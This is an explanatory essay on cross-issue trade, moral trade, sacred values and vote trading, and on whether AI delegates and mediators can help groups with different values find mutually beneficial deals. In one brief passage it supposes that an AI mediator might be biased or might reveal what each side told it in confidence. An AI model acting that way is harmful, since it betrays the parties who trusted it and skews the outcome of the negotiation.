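# Can AI-mediated bargaining produce gains from trade between groups with different values?

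## How a trade across issues can benefit both sides

In a trade across issues, each side yields on an issue it cares less about in return for gains on one it cares more about. Coalition parties make such a trade when one takes the finance ministry and the other takes agriculture. Legislators do it by voting for each other's bills, which political scientists call logrolling. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) extends the idea to people with opposed moral views, who may each think an exchange makes the world better. AI systems can now do some of the bargaining, and a number of researchers hope this will help groups with different values find many deals that they currently miss.

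### Bargaining, fallbacks and surplus

In bargaining, parties exchange offers to try to reach a deal they all accept. A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no deal, and it has no reason to accept less. *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin 2013), a report for the American Political Science Association, illustrates this with a house sale. The seller will take anything above $500,000 and the buyer will pay anything below $600,000. A sale at any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. It is therefore a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, each judged by its own values. The $100,000 gap is the surplus, the parties' total gain over their fallbacks. Haggling over the price only changes how the buyer and seller divide the surplus.

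Adding another issue to a negotiation can create a surplus where there was none. In a classroom exercise that Mansbridge and Martin describe, the owner of a service station wants more than $500,000 for it and the buyer will pay at most $400,000, so no price is acceptable to both. But the owner also wants a job after returning from a long trip, and the buyer will need a manager anyway. An offer of $395,000 plus the job suits both.

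### Two groups and two issues

Suppose groups A and B want opposite outcomes on each of two issues, X and Y. Each group divides 100 points between the issues according to how much it cares about them. A puts 80 on X and 20 on Y, while B puts 30 on X and 70 on Y. A group's position is the side it takes on an issue, and its priorities are how it divides its points. A and B differ in both, but they can trade only because their priorities differ.

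| Settlement | A (80 on X, 20 on Y) | B (30 on X, 70 on Y) | B if it also weighed them 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each issue split down the middle | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A wins X, B wins Y | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| B wins X, A wins Y | 20 | 30 | 80 |

Both groups do better by trading than by splitting both issues, even though splitting looks fair. If A takes X and B takes Y, A goes from 50 points to 80 and B from 50 to 70. Neither group has to change its mind. B still thinks A is wrong about X and has lost that issue completely, but it can accept the loss because Y matters more to it. When the groups' priorities match, as in the last column, their points add up to 100 under every settlement, so whatever one gains the other loses.

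From the even split, A would give up as many as four units of Y for one more unit of X (80 divided by 20). B would give up a unit of X for anything over 0.43 units of Y (30 divided by 70). Any rate between 0.43 and 4 units of Y per unit of X, including the one-for-one swap in the table, therefore benefits both groups. If the two ratios were equal, no rate would benefit both.

Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that two parties can both improve on a settlement exactly when there are issues *i* and *j* such that B holds some of *i*, A holds some of *j*, and *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ > *a*ⱼ*b*ᵢ, where *a* and *b* are A's and B's weights. After a middling settlement, both parties hold some of every issue, so they can both do better exactly when they weight some pair of issues in different ratios.

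The proof needs two assumptions. The issues must be divisible, as a budget or a stretch of land is, and the points must be additive, so that what X is worth to a group doesn't depend on who wins Y. Divisibility matters when both groups care more about the same issue. Say B gives X 60 points and Y 40, so that both groups care more about X. If A took all of X and B took all of Y, B would get 40 points, which is worse than the split. But if B takes all of Y and keeps a quarter of X, B gets 55 and A gets 60. If X can't be divided, the groups can't make that deal unless they accept a lottery that gives A a three-in-four chance of getting X. Ord suggests lotteries for a similar difficulty, where two people would achieve more by working together on one project but each prefers their own.

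Groups can have the same top priority and still gain from a trade. An experiment by Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, provides an example with realistic weights. People played the seller of a basketball jersey in a dispute with a buyer played by an AI, after each side had posted a bad review of the other. On average, the sellers put 38.9 points on refusing a refund, 30.3 on getting the buyer's review taken down and 15.7 on keeping their own review up. The buyer put 57 on getting the refund, 14 on keeping its own review up and 16 on getting the seller's taken down. Both cared most about the refund. Splitting the refund in half and tossing a coin over each review would be worth 43.5 points to the buyer and about 42.5 to a seller with average weights. Both would do better if the buyer got a full refund, the buyer's review came down and the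 seller's stayed up, which would be worth 57 points to the buyer and 46 to the seller.

Hale and Gratch measure the room for such trades as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' weights. The result is 0 when both sides weigh the issues in the same proportions and 1 when they care about entirely different issues. Groups A and B score about 0.4. The buyer and the average seller score only about 0.08, with apologies included as the fourth issue, but a decent deal was still available to them, so a low score doesn't rule out a useful trade.

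### What the fallback does to the trade

So far, the alternative to a trade has been an even split. Suppose instead that without a trade, A is certain to win X and has an even chance of winning Y. A's fallback is then worth 90 points and B's is worth 35. Their priorities differ as much as before, but no deal over these two issues can help both, because B has no share of X left to give up.

Threats can also change a party's fallback. If A makes B's fallback worse and then offers to stop, B's acceptance counts as a Pareto improvement on the threatened outcome. For this reason, Mansbridge and Martin measure gains from the status quo rather than from each party's best available alternative, the usual baseline in negotiation theory. Their choice seems right for judging whether a deal is good, but predicting whether the parties will sign it requires comparing the deal with the threatened outcome.

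A Pareto improvement can still divide the gains unequally. The swap gave A 30 extra points and B only 20. Adjusted Winner, the fair-division method that Aziz and colleagues analyse, would equalise the totals by giving about one eleventh of X back to B, leaving each group with roughly 72.7 points. The groups may well fight over that eleventh, and they can lose the whole trade by doing so. A settlement can also be efficient but unfair. If one side gets everything, for example, no other settlement would make both sides better off.

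Adding the two gains to get a surplus of 50 points assumes that a point means as much to A as to B. Giving each group 100 points only stipulates that equality. In laboratory experiments, researchers avoid this problem by assigning the values themselves. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, so the researchers could compare the surplus each group reached with the largest one possible. Outside the laboratory, there is no such measure. Ord doubts that there is any sensible way to total gains across different moral views, though each trader can still tell whether the deal is better than its own fallback.

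### Compromise, payment and persuasion

Opponents can settle a dispute in other ways, and most real negotiations mix them. Mansbridge and Martin find several in the making of the US Clean Air Act of 1990. At one point the negotiators were stuck on how many cities outside California had to miss an ozone standard before stricter tailpipe controls took effect. One side wanted 10 and the other 12, and Senator John Breaux said there had to be a number in between. In a compromise like this, both sides concede on the same issue, and the deal doesn't depend on their having different priorities.

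Persuasion, by contrast, changes what people want or believe. By the late 1980s scientists had reached a consensus on what causes acid rain, and this persuaded members of Congress before anyone had to offer them anything. Both sides can trade across issues without changing any of their convictions, which makes trading attractive where persuasion has failed for decades.

A trade can also include money. Ord gives the example of a vegetarian who pays other people to stop eating meat. Because money divides finely and nearly everyone has a use for it, a payment can rescue a deal that would otherwise leave one side worse off. But payment also gives more influence to whoever has more money. And some people hold sacred values, which they refuse to weigh against money or other ordinary goods. They may find a cash offer insulting but still consider a deal in which the other side concedes on another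 matter of principle.

Sometimes a conflict can be resolved without either side giving anything up. Mary Parker Follett, who developed the idea of an integrative solution in the 1920s, wanted a library window shut against the draught while another reader wanted air, so they opened a window in the next room. Mansbridge and Martin consider such cases rare, but a similar kind of solution, in which each side gets what it cares about most, matters more for politics. After their war, Israel wanted border land that Egypt wanted back, and any mile one side gained the other would lose. But Egypt cared most about sovereignty and Israel about security, so the 1979 settlement put a demilitarised zone under Egyptian sovereignty. Reaching it required someone to notice that the dispute over land involved two separate issues, which a formula that starts from a fixed list of issues cannot do.

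### AI delegates and AI mediators

An AI can negotiate for one party as a delegate, or serve all the parties as a mediator by proposing deals or wording to them. In Zhu and colleagues' chip game, the delegate made the moves for any player who switched it on, whereas an "advisor" only recommended moves and a "coach" only commented on the player's own. The mediator in Hale and Gratch's experiment could see how both sides had spread their points, and was instructed to stay neutral and guide them towards a voluntary agreement. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks privately with each party before they meet, to learn their preferences and prepare them for the negotiation.

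An AI delegate may misread the people it represents, or may serve them so well that the party with a weaker system loses out. A mediator may be biased or may reveal what each side told it in confidence. A party that learned the other's true fallback could push the other into accepting a deal barely better than that fallback.

### The argument for AI-mediated bargaining

The hope that AI will produce gains from trade between groups with different values rests on five premises:

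1. Groups rank issues differently and will trade over them.
2. The gains to the traders are not outweighed by losses to others.
3. Someone can learn what the groups' priorities are.
4. Someone can find the deals cheaply, and the parties will keep them.
5. AI helps with these things without taking sides or favouring the better equipped.

The traders gain only if their priorities differ, someone can discover those priorities, and both sides keep to the resulting deal. For the deal to be good overall, losses to third parties (anyone affected who took no part in making it) must also be small enough. The premise about AI could be false even if these four conditions are met, in which case people should trade more, but without AI.

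The arithmetic of A and B shows that both groups could gain from a trade, but not whether they would be willing to make it. It treats each group as a single bargainer with one list of weights. Members of Congress who strike a deal must then win over their own party and later their constituents, as Mansbridge and Martin point out, and a package that suits the leaders can fail at either stage.

The arithmetic also omits everyone outside the trade. Add a group C that sides with B on X and cares about nothing else. Under the even split C has 50 points, and after the trade it has none. If points were comparable across groups, C's loss would cancel the whole surplus of A and B. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reviews the theory and experiments on vote trading and concludes that it is typically inefficient, largely because a trade between two voters changes the outcome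 for every voter.

Each side has to know its own priorities and the other side's, according to *What is Logrolling?* from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. People are poor at finding these out. In the service-station exercise, only 39% of pairs thought of the job offer. Telling the buyers to imagine what the seller was thinking raised that to 76%, so much of the failure was a lack of curiosity. In another experiment that Mansbridge and Martin cite, about 20% of negotiators volunteered anything about their own situation and 7% asked about the other side's. People may also be unsure how much each issue matters to them. When Hale and Gratch asked participants to state their preferences again after the dispute, the new rankings correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.58 on average). Even a group that knows its priorities can have good reasons to misstate them.

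Enthusiasm for AI is strongest on the premise about transaction costs, the economists' term for the effort of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI is collapsing these costs, and *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents in digital markets, also predicts that they will fall dramatically. But making search and negotiation easier does not ensure that people keep their promises, and Ord regards lack of trust as the main practical obstacle to moral trade.

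Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the optimistic case for bargaining through AI across a whole society. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds that sufficiently secure systems could act as trusted intermediaries for information that is now too sensitive to share in negotiations. Obadia imagines agents that are people's "faithful representatives", but agents can be faithful to their own sides without reaching a fair deal. Two perfectly loyal agents of unequal skill could still find the trade between A and B and leave nearly all of the gain with one of them.

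## Trades between people with different moral and political values

The arithmetic in the example of groups A and B holds whatever reasons the groups have for their weights. But people often treat a moral conviction differently from a preference about budgets or ministries. They may think it wrong for anyone to act against it, and some refuse to bargain over it. In US surveys, most people say they would accept a trade with a political opponent, even over abortion. In surveys of Israelis and Palestinians, offering money for a concession made many people angrier. The deals differed in what they asked people to give up and what they offered in return, which may help explain the different results.

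### How moral opponents can both gain

Ord, an Oxford philosopher, defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about the suffering of farm animals, and she gives about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. He eats meat because it's a bit more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks several hundred extra dollars a year for the poor is well worth the inconvenience. Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost.

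Victoria and Paul each merely neglect what the other cares about, whereas the donors in Ord's second example directly oppose each other. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher the same amount to a gun-control charity, and the two charities are fighting over the same bill. If the gifts would cancel out, both donors would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both like. Including Oxfam adds an issue on which they can both gain, as the manager's job did for the buyer and seller of the service station.

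The deal can still work if the two donors planned to give different amounts. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he and Rebecca could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could still send $9,000 to gun control. The deal can also work if each thinks their own side's lobbyists are twice as effective as the other's. To Rebecca, the two $1,000 lobbying gifts would then together be worth $500 for gun rights, so she should accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her own lobbyists. Christopher can reason in the same way about gun control.

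Ord calls a moral trade "pure" if both sides consider the result morally better and "mixed" if only one side does, as when a vegetarian pays people to give up meat. Ord's definition of moral trade excludes a swap of a car for a website redesign between two charity directors, because their different needs make the swap possible, even if their moral views also differ.

### Keeping the deal, and whether it changed anything

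Ord divides the problem of trust into two parts. One is factual trust, which is confidence that the other side is keeping the deal. Victoria can't see most of Paul's meals, and Paul can't see her bank account. They could show each other receipts and end the deal if either cheats, which gives both a reason to comply as long as they want the deal to continue. Or they could each leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if caught cheating. If cheating is worth $200 to Paul and Victoria has a one in ten chance of catching him, a deposit of more than $2,000 makes his expected loss from cheating larger than his gain.

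Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul was going to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria's money has bought nothing for animals. This is harder to deal with because Paul has not breached anything that a contract could punish. Paul may not even know whether he would have become a vegetarian without the deal, and the longer it runs, the harder that is to judge. Ordinary trade rarely has this problem, because buyers don't expect sellers to give their goods away. Friends are more likely to do what you want for nothing, but also more likely to tell you honestly whether they would have. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in deals that last no more than a year or so, between friends or people of known character. That seriously restricts the prospects for such trades between large groups of strangers.

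The prospect of a deal can also change how people behave beforehand. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord expects people would stop making offers if these did more harm than good. This would limit the damage, but it would also prevent deals that honest people could have made.

A website called RePledge tried to turn Rebecca and Christopher's deal into a market for the 2012 US presidential election. Its co-founder Eric Zolt, a law professor, described it in Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) as "Match.com for political opposites". Supporters of each candidate would pledge money and name a charity. The site would cancel equal amounts from each side, send that money to the charities and pass any excess to the candidate with more money pledged. The US Federal Election Commission's *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) gives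 an example in which ten people pledge $100 each to Candidate X and twenty pledge $20 each to Candidate Y. Y's $400 cancels $400 of X's $1,000, so charities receive $800 and X receives $600, the same lead over Y that X would have had without the site.

RePledge handled factual trust well, because the payment company would put a hold on each member's card and nobody could withdraw a pledge after that. It did less about counterfactual trust. A supporter of Y who had always meant to give $20 to charity could pledge it to Y instead, which would cancel $20 of X's money while the $20 still went to charity. If a supporter of X did the same, 60% of the pledge would go to X's campaign, so only bluffers on the side that pledges more lose money they meant for charity. Members could also send their candidate a second donation outside the site.

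The site never arranged a trade. According to Ord, the FEC split 3–3 on Zolt's first request. A draft opinion in *AO 2012-08* (2012) would have refused permission because a corporation may not facilitate campaign contributions. The FEC approved the plan in November 2015, in time for the next presidential election. In the draft paper *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), the Oxford political scientist Pelc attributes the failure to a lack of money. Zolt estimated that running the platform in 2012 would have cost $2 million, mostly for a card payment system. So law and set-up costs were enough to stop this trade before anyone could find out whether the public wanted it.

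### Can people with absolute duties trade?

Moral trade most obviously suits consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and usually don't mind who brings the results about. Deontologists, who believe in duties that hold whatever the results, can trade too, but many of them accept side constraints, which forbid some acts even when the benefit would be large. A side constraint limits what people can offer in a trade, but not what they can ask for. Someone who thinks eating meat is forbidden can't agree to eat it in return for a donation, but Victoria can offer Paul a donation to the poor, because giving it breaks no rule of hers. Ord points out that none of the examples requires anyone to break a side constraint.

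A deontologist might also object that motives matter, so Victoria's gift to the poor may have no moral worth if she gives only because of a bargain. Ord replies that Paul may still deserve credit for getting her to give, and that a moral theory would be strange if it implied that the world is no better when poor people get help. We already give people non-moral reasons to do the right thing, such as the threat of prison for murder.

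Pelc raises a different worry, that trade makes good behaviour conditional. A supporter of abortion rights wants other people to accept a principle, and may not be satisfied if they comply only as part of an exchange. But a Kantian could welcome a freely chosen exchange because it respects the other person's reason. Ord's replies seem to show that a deontologist can value the outcome of a moral trade, but they don't show that the deontologist will think it permissible to make one, because bargaining over a principle may itself count as betraying it.

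However, strict rules can help with trust. Someone who believes breaking a promise is always wrong is a good trading partner. Under most forms of consequentialism, as Ord admits, people should break a deal if doing so would do more good and nobody could punish them or hold it against them later.

Virtue ethicists, who care most about character, have another reason to trade. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, so Paul might become more compassionate by eating as a compassionate person would. If that happened, Paul would eventually keep to the diet even without Victoria's donations, and she could no longer be sure whether they were affecting what he ate.

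### When people care about what others do

Pelc argues that moral trade differs from ordinary trade because people want others to share their moral views, but not necessarily their tastes. If you like blueberries, you are better off when your neighbour prefers raspberries, because the two of you can swap. But if you think eating meat is wrong, you would be best off if everyone agreed with you, and trade is only second best. Greater variety in tastes may make everyone richer, but greater moral disagreement does not, even though it creates more opportunities to trade.

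Pelc's definition is therefore narrower than Ord's. Suppose a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can observe their holy days. Both gain morally, but neither minds what the other does on those days, so Pelc counts the swap as ordinary trade. Ord's definition seems to include it, since it covers cases where two people's moral views give them different duties. Pelc's definition is more useful for studying political conflict, where people mostly do mind what the other side does.

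People can make such trades across two separate issues, as opponents on a single issue, or when they share a value but one holds it more strongly. In Pelc's example with separate issues, a vegetarian agrees to give up proprietary software for a year and an advocate of open-source software agrees to give up meat for the same year. This is close to an ideal case because the deal only inconveniences each of them. It would fail if the vegetarian needed proprietary software for work and cared less about the other person's year without meat than about the trouble of switching. Both of Ord's trust problems also arise, since neither person can check what the other eats or installs at home, and someone willing to consider the deal may already have been leaning toward making the change without it.

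Pelc also claims that a population in which each person cares about only one issue, different from everyone else's, could do as well through trade as a population in complete agreement. Each person would cooperate on the others' issues in return for their cooperation on his or her own. This is true only if bargaining takes no time, money or other resources. If a million people dealt in pairs, they would need about 500 billion agreements.

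The Amazon Fund is Pelc's example of a value that both sides hold, but one holds more strongly. Norway pays into the fund, which, as Pelc describes it, compensates Brazilian farmers for leaving rainforest standing. Both countries value the forest, but Brazil is poorer and gives more weight to development. If saving a hectare is worth $500 to Norway and clearing it is worth $300 to a farmer, any payment in between benefits both. Norway should keep paying until saving the next hectare is worth no more to Norway than clearing it is worth to the farmer. Pelc calls this "moral price equalization", after a theorem about how trade brings wages and rents in different countries closer together.

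The fund is a less clear example of moral trade than the vegetarian's deal. If the farmers keep the money, only Norway gains morally and the trade is mixed. Pelc can treat it as moral on both sides by supposing that Brazil would spend the money on another moral goal, such as relieving poverty. Counterfactual trust is a bigger problem, because Norway gains only from forest that someone would otherwise have cleared, and nobody can observe how much that is. A landowner could also threaten to clear more land to get more money, like the person who starts eating meat in the hope of a payment.

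Pelc thinks polarization leaves less room for moral trade. It moves people further apart on each issue and also ties issues together, so that a person's party increasingly predicts their views on climate change, vaccination and religion. The software advocate can easily offer to give up meat for a year because diet is unrelated to software. If vegetarianism came to signal support for the other party, the same offer would feel disloyal.

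A and B, however, took opposite sides on both of their issues and still gained from trading, so two parties who disagree about everything can still have something to trade. They have nothing to trade when their priorities are also the same, or when they stop caring about the issues separately and want only to see the other party lose. Polarization may well produce these conditions, but evidence that people's positions line up with their party's isn't enough to show that it does.

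### What Americans say about trading with the other side

Pelc tested the idea on people who oppose each other on a single issue, because that looked like the hardest case. In the first of two surveys, 2,244 Americans imagined having $100 for a cause on their own side and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the other side. The causes were Democratic and Republican for half of the respondents, and pro-choice and pro-life for the other half. In the scenario, a mutual friend suggested that both give their money to a charity instead. Respondents had already chosen this charity from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group.

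Most people accepted the deal, with 86.2% agreeing to it for party donations and 73% for abortion-related donations. People with strong views on the issue supported it less, but their average support was still 6.48 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 7.16 for people with weaker views.

Pelc also asked respondents to choose the main reason they might think twice.

| Main worry | Party donations | Abortion-related donations |
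|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People shouldn't make deals about political or moral beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust was the most common worry on both issues, which supports Ord's view that trust is the main practical obstacle. But the fear of betraying one's beliefs was three times as common for abortion as for party donations. Together, the two objections of principle made up 18% of answers about party donations and 29% of those about abortion.

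Pelc's model helps explain why people with strong views hold back. A donor's satisfaction is γ × (own side's donation − other side's donation) + α × (money to the shared charity), where γ is how much the donor cares about the political contest and α is how much they care about the charity. If both people donate to their parties, the political terms cancel and each gets 0. If both keep the deal, each gets 200α. If only one keeps the deal, that donor gets 100α − 100γ and the cheat gets 100α + 100γ.

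Pelc predicts from this model that stronger views make the deal less attractive. But if both sides keep the deal, the gain is 200α however strongly the donor feels. Strong views matter because they raise both the temptation to cheat and the cost of being cheated. A donor who thinks Taylor will keep the deal with probability *p* should accept when γ/α is below (1 + *p*)/(1 − *p*). Someone who cares three times as much about the political contest as about the charity needs to be at least 50% confident that Taylor will keep the deal, and someone who cares nine times as much needs to be at least 80% confident. If the model is roughly right, a credible guarantee against cheating would do more to win over strong partisans than a better charity would.

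The model also points to a weakness in the survey. If a donor's α is greater than their γ, they do better by giving to the charity regardless of what Taylor does. Some of the 86% may have preferred a children's hospital to a political party, in which case they didn't need a trade. Pelc didn't ask what respondents would do with the $100 if Taylor refused. The scenario also told respondents that Taylor really intended to donate, which removed the problem of counterfactual trust.

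Before the offer, half the respondents read a short explanation of logrolling in Congress and the other half read about how a bill becomes law. Reading about logrolling significantly lowered acceptance, though Pelc had expected it to make moral trade seem normal. The effect was larger than that of sex or religious belief. People may dislike deals between politicians and have carried that dislike over to their own decision, or the comparison may have made a charitable agreement look like the sale of a principle.

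Pelc leans towards the second explanation because the effect appeared among people who mostly reason in terms of duties (a coefficient of −0.214) and was close to zero among those who mostly reason from consequences (0.006). But the second group was small, and the 95% confidence interval for its coefficient (−0.221 to 0.232) includes the first group's estimate, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

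In the second survey, Pelc tried to make the deal less appealing. The survey ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign, and included only Democrats and Republicans, with 2,139 respondents in total. The shared cause was conserving public parks, which Pelc chose because few people would feel strongly about it. Even so, 83% accepted the deal, including 88% of moderate partisans and 78% of strong ones. Atheists were more willing to accept than believers, and among believers, the more religious were less willing. A tendency to reason from consequences had a weak positive link with acceptance in the first survey but no link in the second.

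Describing the opponent as "strongly committed" instead of moderate made almost no difference (83% versus 82%). Pelc had expected a committed opponent to be a more attractive partner, since stopping that person's donation achieves more. He suggests that dislike of strong opponents cancelled out this advantage. A simpler explanation is that, in the model, a donor's satisfaction doesn't depend on how strongly the opponent feels, and the sum at stake was $100 either way.

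Pelc also looked at whether agreeing to a trade makes people more tolerant of the other party. Respondents who had just learned that their opponent had accepted were slightly more tolerant, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that moral trade may reduce polarization by fostering tolerance. Neither version was among the publications listed on Pelc's website in January 2026, so the more cautious result in the full earlier draft is the better guide for now.

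All of these choices were hypothetical, and many respondents would probably never have given $100 to a party in the first place. The surveys show that most Americans don't find such a deal repugnant, but they provide much less evidence about how many committed donors would sign up.

### When offering more makes things worse

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is wrong. Psychologists call an exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary one a taboo trade-off. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock) gives the example of asking parents how much money their children are worth. Most parents would find the question offensive as well as hard to answer.

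Tetlock and colleagues first asked student political activists about 14 kinds of transaction. Five were routine, such as buying a house or paying a doctor. The other nine involved things that Americans can't legally sell or that many think they shouldn't, including organs, votes and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 2.68 for the routine transactions and 4.48 for the other nine. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the second group, but the 12 libertarians hardly minded. Whether a trade is taboo therefore depends on a person's community as well as on the thing for sale.

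A second experiment, with 228 people, tested how people judge someone for deliberating over such a choice. A hospital director could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old called Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 1.51 when the director quickly chose to save Johnny and 3.43 when he thought long and hard first. It was highest, at 5.71, when he thought long and hard and then spent the money on the hospital. In other versions, the director had one liver and two dying boys, which Tetlock and colleagues call a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. In those versions, people thought better of the director for taking time to decide.

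This makes it harder to find trades by asking people about their priorities. Dividing 100 points between the issues, as A and B did, forces people to compare them. Someone with a sacred value may refuse to make that comparison, and may think less of a leader who agrees to make it.

Some sacred values are flexible. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone describes it as routine or tragic. *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) adds that most of this research involved low stakes. It argues that people must become less deferential to sacred values as the stakes rise, because nobody has unlimited resources for every sacred cause.

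Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The researchers classed respondents as absolutists if they rejected any compromise on the issue, however much it would benefit their people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees. The others also opposed compromise but did not rule it out in all circumstances.

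Each person then judged a hypothetical peace deal. A third of each group, chosen at random, saw only the basic deal. Another third saw the same deal with a material benefit, and the rest saw it with a concession by the other side on one of its own sacred values. The researchers ran two versions in each group, including these:

| Group | What their side would give up | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
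|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year from the US to Israel for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year from Israel to each Palestinian family for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | The right to return to homes in Israel | $1 billion a year from the US and the EU to Palestine for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

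The material benefit reduced opposition among people who weren't absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. Benefits other than cash could also have this effect. In one version, the deal would have given settlers a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by about half, and the odds of intense support for a violent response among settlers by three quarters. The researchers had tried to choose concessions that changed nothing in practice. Under the settlers' basic deal, for instance, Israel would already take in no refugees, so the concession added only a renunciation of the right of return. The concessions also did not make people more confident that the deal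 would work.

Political leaders told the researchers much the same. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Scott Atran, one of the researchers, writes in a 2018 article for the Library of Social Science that material offers can backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians too.

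An offer to the settlers worth $100 billion in total made the absolutists angrier, which is evidence against the idea that sacred values always give way when the price is high enough. But respondents lost nothing by refusing a deal in a survey, and a government that has to pay for a war might behave differently. The symbolic concessions reduced anger and support for violence, but the researchers didn't show that absolutists would have accepted the deals.

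### Which trades people accept

Pelc's respondents and the absolutists were asked for very different things. A pro-life donor who accepts Taylor's deal doesn't have to agree that abortion is permissible or vote for a law that allows it, and if the two donations would have cancelled out, the pro-life cause loses nothing. But an absolutist settler who accepts the peace deal gives up the land they are committed to keeping. This difference fits Ord's treatment of side constraints, in which people can trade as long as they don't hand over the thing they have a duty to protect.

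Sacred values can be compatible with trade. *The price of not putting a price on love* describes a sacred good in economic terms as one whose loss no amount of an ordinary good can make up for. If group A regards X as sacred and Y as ordinary, it will never give up any X for Y, but it will gladly give up Y to get more X. Two groups with different sacred values could therefore be excellent trading partners. The difficult conflicts are those in which both groups hold the same thing sacred, as with Jerusalem.

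Reactions to a trade also depend on what people get in return. For the same loss, the absolutists in Ginges and colleagues' surveys reacted better to a sacrifice by the other side than to money. Pelc's deal was similar in that both donors gave up the same kind of thing, the money went to a good cause, and neither donor made a profit.

Vote swapping among citizens follows this pattern too. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states. In 2000, a supporter of the minor candidate Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could agree to vote for Al Gore in return for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the result, and Nader kept the same national total, which he needed for federal funding. Thousands of people posted offers, according to Ord. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that such swaps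 are protected speech if people make them honestly and "without money changing hands". Selling a vote was one of the transactions that outraged Tetlock's activists.

It's still unclear which of these differences matters most, because Americans redirecting an imaginary $100 differ in too many ways from settlers who might lose their homes. The comparisons within each study are more informative. Pelc kept the deal the same and changed the issue from party politics to abortion, and acceptance fell by 13 percentage points. Ginges and colleagues kept the issue the same and changed what people got in return, and that alone turned a harmful offer into a helpful one. A useful next experiment would let Pelc's donors keep the $100 instead of giving it to charity. If acceptance collapsed, the problem would be personal profit, and Ord's idea of a special currency that people could exchange only for moral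 services might help. But a new currency would not persuade people who object to any bargaining over a principle, as 17% of Pelc's respondents did in the case of abortion.

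## Vote trading in theory and in the laboratory

When Paul gives up meat in return for Victoria's donation, nobody else has to change their diet. But a vote trade can pass a law that binds everyone, including people who had no part in the deal. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether this makes vote trading bad for the group as a whole, starting with a defence of the practice.

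### The case for trading votes

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made that defence in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *Simple Majority Voting*, they point out that majority rule counts votes equally however strongly people feel, so a majority that barely cares can defeat a minority that cares a great deal. If trading is possible, the minority can offer the least enthusiastic members of the majority support on other issues in exchange for their votes, and both will be better off. Trading changes the result only when the minority feels more strongly, because a majority that cares as much can make counteroffers.

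In their main example, 100 farmers in a township vote on repairs to local roads and share the cost of each repair through a tax. Only four or five farmers depend on any one road, so without vote trading every repair would be voted down. With trading, farmers promise to vote for repairs to each other's roads, and the roads get repaired.

Buchanan and Tullock saw that the farmers would then tend to spend too much. Suppose, to simplify, that each farmer has a separate road and that a repair costs $100, or $1 for each of the 100 farmers. If 51 farmers agree to vote for each other's repairs, each of them pays $51 in tax and gets a repaired road. They gain if a repair is worth more than $51 to its user, even though it costs the township $100. The other 49 pay $51 each and get nothing, so they look for deals of their own, and the coalitions overlap until every road gets repaired. Everyone then pays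 $100, which leaves them all better off than without trading if a repair is worth $150 to each farmer, but worse off if it is worth $60.

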